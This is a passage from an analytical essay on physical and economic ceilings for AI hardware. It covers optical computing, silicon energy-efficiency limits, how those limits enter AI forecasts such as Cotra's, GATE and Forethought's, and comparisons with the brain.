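The last term is the energy needed to set the n² weights. Suppose a conversion takes 1 picojoule. With n = 1,000 and weights that never change, the conversions use only 2 femtojoules per multiplication, while Rubin uses about 100 femtojoules for a 4-bit multiplication and addition. But if the optical chip loads new weights after every ten lists, the conversions use 102 femtojoules per multiplication and the advantage disappears, even before counting the energy used by the laser and the memory.

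Optical components are big. The infrared light used in optical chips has a wavelength of about 450 nm inside silicon, nearly ten times the gate pitch of a leading process. An optical chip can therefore hold far fewer weights than an electronic memory of the same area, which makes frequent reloading of weights hard to avoid for large models. Light beams also normally pass through each other without interacting, so the steps between a model's layers that are not simple multiplication and addition usually need electronics, and another round of conversions between light and electrical signals.

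Higher precision takes much more energy here too. The number of photons that reach a detector varies randomly by about its square root, so a b-bit result takes roughly 4ᵇ photons. An 8-bit result needs about 65,000 photons, or 8 femtojoules, which is small if a thousand multiplications share it. A 16-bit result needs over four billion photons, or about half a nanojoule.

Optical arithmetic could allow faster or more efficient computing for low-precision calculations that reuse the same weights many times. For most other work, the converters and the memory become the limit. In its plans for 2028, Nvidia uses light to connect chips, which takes only one conversion at each end, and still does the arithmetic with transistors.

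## What a hardware ceiling means for AI forecasts

No alternative to conventional silicon is ready to take over AI computing, so most forecasters start from silicon's ceiling. Ho and colleagues estimate that ceiling at about 207 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Predicting when chips will reach it requires a growth rate for efficiency. Using that date to forecast AI progress also requires assumptions about spending, software and how much computation human-level ability takes.

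### From headroom to dates

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the growth in AI hardware's energy efficiency at roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, the 207-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues would take about 16 years, or until 2038 counting from the H100's release in 2022. One standard deviation either way in their estimate gives 11 to 21 years, or 2033 to 2043. The ceiling that Forethought derives from the Landauer limit is 6.5 orders of magnitude above the chips of early 2025. At the same rate, hardware would reach it in about 44 years, around 2069.

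The table gives the number of years at other growth rates.

| Growth per year | 41-fold (one SD below) | 207-fold | 1,040-fold (one SD above) | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 33 | 47 | 61 | 132 |
| 20% | 20 | 29 | 38 | 82 |
| 30% | 14 | 20 | 26 | 57 |
| 40% | 11 | 16 | 21 | 44 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 | 17 | 37 |

The date when hardware reaches its ceiling depends more on the growth rate than on the ceiling's exact height. At 40 per cent growth a year, a ceiling five times as high delays that date by less than five years, whereas halving the growth rate delays it by 13.

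Chip efficiency has already fallen behind the schedule of 40 per cent growth a year. At that rate, 16-bit arithmetic would have become 3.8 times as efficient between 2022 and 2026, but Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 12 per cent a year. Rubin's 16-bit efficiency can still rise about 130-fold before it reaches the ceiling. Chips would get there by about 2041 if growth returned to 40 per cent a year, and by about 2069 if it stayed at 12. At 4 bits, efficiency can rise about 240-fold, which would take until 2042 at 40 per cent a year.

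These dates assume that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling. If growth followed a logistic curve instead, chips would have reached only about half the ceiling by those dates.

### Four forecasts with a ceiling

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Cotra expected the price of computation to fall by about six orders of magnitude from 2020 and then level off. The fall would come from smaller transistors, specialised hardware and cheaper production. If price-performance improved by 49 per cent a year, it would reach that limit by about 2055. At 32 per cent, the trend for successive AI chips, it would take until about 2070.

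*Predicting GPU Performance* fits a model to 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in 32-bit speed, so the researchers extended both trends until each hit a limit. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in 2030, at a size most likely between 0.7 and 3 nm. Designers then keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each until about 2033, when speed stops growing. The predicted plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

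The size limit in this model is less physical than it looks, because the researchers measured transistor size by node name, which no longer matches any real dimension of the chip. The model also leaves out stacked chips and the tensor cores that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Its figure for price-performance at the limit, 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, seems to be wrong, because that is how much one such chip would compute in three years, before dividing by its price.

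*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, derives a ceiling on price-performance from Ho and colleagues' ceiling on energy efficiency. It supposes that electricity falls from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 1 cent, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules:

5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J × 3.6 × 10⁸ J/$ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP/$

Spread over a ten-year lifetime, this is 10²³ FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware. An H100 delivers about 10¹⁸, which leaves five orders of magnitude of headroom. The default ceiling is generous because it effectively counts only the cost of electricity and assumes 4-bit operations, while the H100 figure is for 16-bit operations. With 16-bit operations for both, the headroom is about four orders of magnitude. Users can set the ceiling up to two orders of magnitude higher or lower.

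GATE makes growth slow down as hardware approaches the ceiling:

growth rate = g × (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H₀)

Here g is the growth rate without a ceiling, H is current price-performance, H₀ its starting value and H_max the ceiling. If g is constant, this is a Gompertz curve, which slows from the start. Steady growth of 40 per cent a year gives a 207-fold gain in 16 years, but GATE's curve, starting at the same rate, gives only a 29-fold gain. Under the default settings, a tenfold increase in research spending raises g by only 38 per cent.

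A separate limit in GATE applies to the world's total computation. The model multiplies the silicon ceiling by 1 per cent of the solar energy that reaches Earth, which gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. The power involved is about 1,700 terawatts, or 90 times the world's present energy use. If it came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would warm the planet almost as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Usable computation approaches the cap according to

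usable = Q/(1 + Q/cap)

where Q is what the installed chips could do without the limit. If Q grows exponentially, usable computation follows exactly a logistic curve. The cap is remote, however. At the start of 2026 the world's AI chips could perform about 10³⁰ 8-bit operations a year, eight orders of magnitude less.

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, writing for Forethought, asked how far progress could go if AI systems took over the research and the factories. They estimate the room for improvement in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms:

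- Chip technology could add about 2 orders of magnitude with present technology, and 6 in total near the Landauer limit.
- Chip production could add about 5 using energy captured on Earth, and 9 more using all the Sun's output.
- Software could add about 12 or 13. (The original note from February 2025 has 13, and a revision a month later has 12.)

Their allowance for energy on Earth works out to 1,000 to 3,000 terawatts, which agrees well with GATE's. They used a different method, starting from AI's share of world electricity and multiplying by how much that share, and then solar power, could grow.

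Parts of all four forecasts are now out of date:

| Forecast | What levels off | Ceiling | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Price of computation | 6 orders of magnitude below 2020 | Six years of the decline have already happened |
| Epoch AI's GPU model | 32-bit speed of one chip | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Nvidia's RTX 5090 reached about 10¹⁴ in 2025 |
| *GATE* | Price-performance | 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar | The H100 is no longer the leading chip |
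| Forethought | Chips, production and software | 2 to 6, 5, and 12 or 13 orders of magnitude | GPT-6 used far less computation than expected, and AI uses more electricity |

For the software estimate in the last row, the original note assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs while growing up. Davidson and colleagues added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than a brain. Our World in Data gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, roughly three orders of magnitude more than the brain. With that figure, the same method gives a midpoint of 11 orders of magnitude instead of 13.

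The estimate for electricity has changed faster. Davidson and colleagues put AI's share of world electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. At full load, they would use nearly 1 per cent of the world's average electricity supply, which leaves room for perhaps a tenfold to thirtyfold increase.

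### More chips and more power

Total computing capacity can keep growing after chips stop improving, because companies can buy more of them. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of these annual growth rates is 1.4, which matches the 40 per cent annual improvement in efficiency. If chips had stopped improving, the computing record would still have doubled every ten months.

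The same holds for the whole world. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, growth in spending must account for the remaining factor of 1.7. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, has a similar split, with 1.35-fold a year from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at this rate, new computing power would still double about every 16 months.

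Spending can't grow like this for long, though. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world economic output in under five years and all of it in about nine. The economy might grow much faster if AI automates a lot of work, and GATE includes this effect. Without that faster growth, spending has to slow down in the early 2030s, before chips are likely to reach even the lower estimates of silicon's ceiling.

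Leading AI companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Their combined share can therefore rise at most fivefold, and after that they can grow only as fast as total production.

Power has a similar limit. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. If the record capacity kept doubling every ten months, one site would need the world's entire electricity supply within ten years. Construction is quick for now. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory. But *GATE* models the cost of expansion as rising more than quadratically with speed, because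 suppliers of specialised equipment cannot grow quickly.

If both chip technology and annual production stopped growing, the stock of computing power would rise for a few more years and then level off, when new chips only replaced old ones:

final stock = annual production ÷ depreciation rate

GATE assumes that 30 per cent of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the stock would level off at 3.3 years of production. But chips become obsolete mainly because better ones replace them. If chips stopped improving, owners could keep them until they failed. With a ten-year lifetime, the final stock would be three times as large.

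### Software against hardware

Forecasts of AI also depend on software, since a better training method can achieve the same result with less computation. GATE cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Halving every 9 months is a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Training computation for leading language models grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, of which better chips contribute about 0.17. By this estimate, effective compute, which combines the software gain with the growth in training computation, grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, and chips directly supply about 15 per cent of that growth. If chips stopped improving, growth would fall to 0.93 orders of magnitude a year.

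The direct contribution may be even smaller at Anthropic. Kaplan, its chief science officer, argues that recent gains in capabilities have come mostly from better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, says he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. His evidence, according to the report, includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's combined index of AI benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning and other later work.

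Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, so although these scores are evidence against relying on pretraining alone, they aren't evidence that hardware is unimportant. Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026. The largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the announcement. Nesov guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.

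A hardware ceiling would also slow software progress, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's supply of new chips does, then in this model the pace of software progress rises 51 per cent a year, even with no additional researchers. If chips stopped improving and compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, the pace would rise about 26 per cent a year. AI systems that do research could make up for this by adding labour, but each doubling of labour raises the pace by less than 50 per cent.

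Some algorithms improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Part of what researchers have recorded as software progress may therefore come from larger runs, and that part would stop if runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect on forecasts is small, because companies probably measure progress over a few months, during which the size of their runs changes little.

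How much software could eventually compensate for flat hardware depends on how far software efficiency can improve, which nobody knows well. GATE's documentation gives a default maximum gain of 10⁴ in one place and 10⁵ in another, with a range from 50 to 10⁸. It supports this partly with the example of an image classifier that took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. A theoretical minimum for the number of weights suggests that 10¹¹ FLOP could have been enough, a saving of ten orders of magnitude. Another argument is that the gain of four orders of magnitude since 2014 will be repeated. If software improves by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year from 2025, it would reach GATE's default limits between 2035 and 2038, about when silicon would run out of headroom at the old 40 per cent rate. It would not reach Forethought's limit of 12 or 13 orders of magnitude until the 2050s.

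### Is the ceiling below human-level ability?

Some people go further and conclude from physical limits that hardware will stop improving before AI can match a human. In *Brain Efficiency*, a long forum post from 2022 that often comes up in this debate, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency that physics allows for an irreversible computer of its kind. Much of the case concerns wiring. Cannell modelled a wire as a chain of steps about a nanometre long, each of which must dissipate a minimum amount of energy to pass a bit on reliably. On this view, the brain's 20 watts are hard to improve on because the brain uses much of its energy to send signals.

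Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, and others replied in 2023 that no law of physics sets a minimum loss per nanometre of wire. The loss depends on the wire's capacitance, the voltage and how quickly the voltage changes, all of which designers can alter. Optical fibre shows that the limit in Cannell's model applies to a particular way of sending signals. A fibre link that sends a bit 100 metres with 5 picojoules uses 5 × 10⁻²³ joules per nanometre, about an eightieth of kT. Fibre wouldn't help much over the very short distances inside a brain, where the fixed energy needed to convert a signal into light would be far too high.

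Human-level AI would still be possible even if Cannell is right about efficiency. The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at that power, and a machine can use far more. New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would run about 50 million brains. Cannell expected AI to match the brain at around a kilowatt per copy, and used the efficiency argument mainly against the idea that AI could quickly become vastly more efficient than people.

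A rough comparison with chips leads to the same conclusion. GATE cites Cotra's estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. That is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which at 20 watts is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule.

| | FLOP/J | Relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 0.04 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.4 |
| Brain | 5 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Silicon ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 6 |
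| Silicon ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 94 |

By this estimate, one Rubin performs 35 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the brain and uses about 90 times the power. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, one Rubin performs fewer operations per second than the brain, but a rack of 72 performs as many as 25 brains. At that figure, the maximum efficiency of silicon for 4-bit operations is about the same as the brain's efficiency.

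Memory is a bigger difficulty than arithmetic. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. Storing one 4-bit number for each would take 50 terabytes, the memory of about 170 Rubin chips. Together they would draw around 300 kilowatts, but they could run many copies of the same model at once, which the brain can't do.

The systems of late 2026 are a better basis for forecasts than comparisons with the brain, because nobody knows whether a model needs as many weights as the brain has synapses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that publicly available models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR, where they work, attributes 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, while Tadepalli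 puts the share below half. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Developers made these gains on chips that are still about two orders of magnitude below silicon's estimated efficiency ceiling.
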